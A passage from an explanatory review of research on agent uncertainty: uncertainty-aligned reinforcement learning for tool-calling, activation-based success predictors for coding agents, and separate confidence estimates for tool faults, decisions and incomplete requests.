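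Training that rewards only correct decisions can make confidence less informative. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user and admitting that it couldn't help. The share of cases they classify as "wrong decision but low uncertainty" rose from 34.50% to 70.21%. They measured uncertainty from the probabilities of the model's words. Adding a reward for assigning lower probabilities to wrong decisions restored much of the difference in uncertainty between correct and wrong decisions. This reward teaches the model when to call a tool, but not how to tell whether the tool's reply is correct.

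### Confidence read from internal activations

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word, may contain information about success that is missing from the text it writes. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tests two predictors of success on coding agents that worked with a command line, a database or Python. The Action Representation Probe averages the activations at the end of each action, compresses them to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression to recorded outcomes. Latent Trajectory Dynamics uses 28 features of how the activations change during the run, including after feedback from the environment.

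Across three models and three types of task, one of these predictors always had the highest AUROC and the lowest Brier score. For the largest model, the first predictor's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, compared with 0.66 to 0.74 for Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which is based on word probabilities. Calibration didn't improve as consistently. After recalibration, average word probability had an ECE of only 0.006 for one model on command-line tasks, but its AUROC was 0.48, so it was practically a constant forecast.

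Mammen and colleagues removed tasks with corrupt reference answers, Python tasks in which the test software crashed, and runs they couldn't replay faithfully. The outcomes are therefore largely free of such faults, so the predictors come closer to estimating success in a working environment, at least for the remaining runs.

Neither predictor separates tool faults from model errors, because each outputs a single probability of success. The first uses activations from just before the environment responds to each action, so a fault in an earlier reply can affect its estimate through the agent's next action, but a fault in the last reply can't. The second's input includes the model's reaction to feedback, so a fault in the last reply could change its estimate too. A fault-rate test would show whether it does. To estimate the share of failures the tool causes, an evaluator could train another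 predictor on runs with labelled faults and check that it still works on types of fault that weren't in its training data.

### Asking for separate confidences

Operators who can't access a model's activations can ask it for more than one uncertainty estimate. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev asks the agent at each step how confident it is that its action will help, and separately how incomplete the user's request is. The second estimate runs from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing), and the agent has to ask for clarification if it is 0.5 or higher.

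He removed details from half the tasks in a simulated shop and a simulated household and tested five models. The agents recognised incomplete requests better than agents that gave a single confidence, with an F1 score about 0.28 higher on average across the five models. F1 combines the share of incomplete requests the agents caught with the share of their questions that were justified. This would help the rebooking agent with the ambiguous request for a seat to London.

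The confidences were still poorly calibrated. GPT-5.1's calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, and it was overconfident on every benchmark with every prompt. Average success over all models and benchmarks was 28.6% with the simplest prompt, 27.8% when the agent could see its earlier confidences and 27.0% when it also had to assess the request. Matsnev attributes the decline to the extra work. But the 1.6-point difference could be due to chance, because its standard error is about 1.3 points with roughly 2,500 runs per prompt, if the runs are treated as independent.

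In the study's simulated household, a score that multiplies the step confidences together seemed to predict failure very well. But replacing the confidences with random numbers still gave an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, and the number of steps alone gave 0.96 to 0.99. Time-outs make runs longer, so in a fault-rate test such a score could appear to detect faults even if the agent's stated confidence never changed.

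Matsnev's prompts don't give the agent a separate way to report tool faults. A time-out doesn't make the request less complete, so the agent can express doubt about the service only by lowering its confidence in the action. That confidence score then reflects both how unreliable the service is and how difficult the decision is.

One could add a third question, asking for the probability that the tool replies so far are correct. Whether the answers really separate the sources can be tested by changing one thing at a time:

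| Change to the rebooking task | Confidence in the tool replies | Confidence in its own decision if the replies are correct | Uncertainty about the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| More visible tool faults | Falls | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| More complicated fare rules | Stays the same | Falls | Stays the same |
| Less detail from the passenger | Stays the same | Stays the same | Rises |

If all three confidence scores move together whenever a task gets harder, the agent is reporting the same general doubt three times. If its confidence in the tool replies falls only when the service fails, the operator can use that score to decide whether to search again or check another source. Faults that produce no error may leave the score unchanged.
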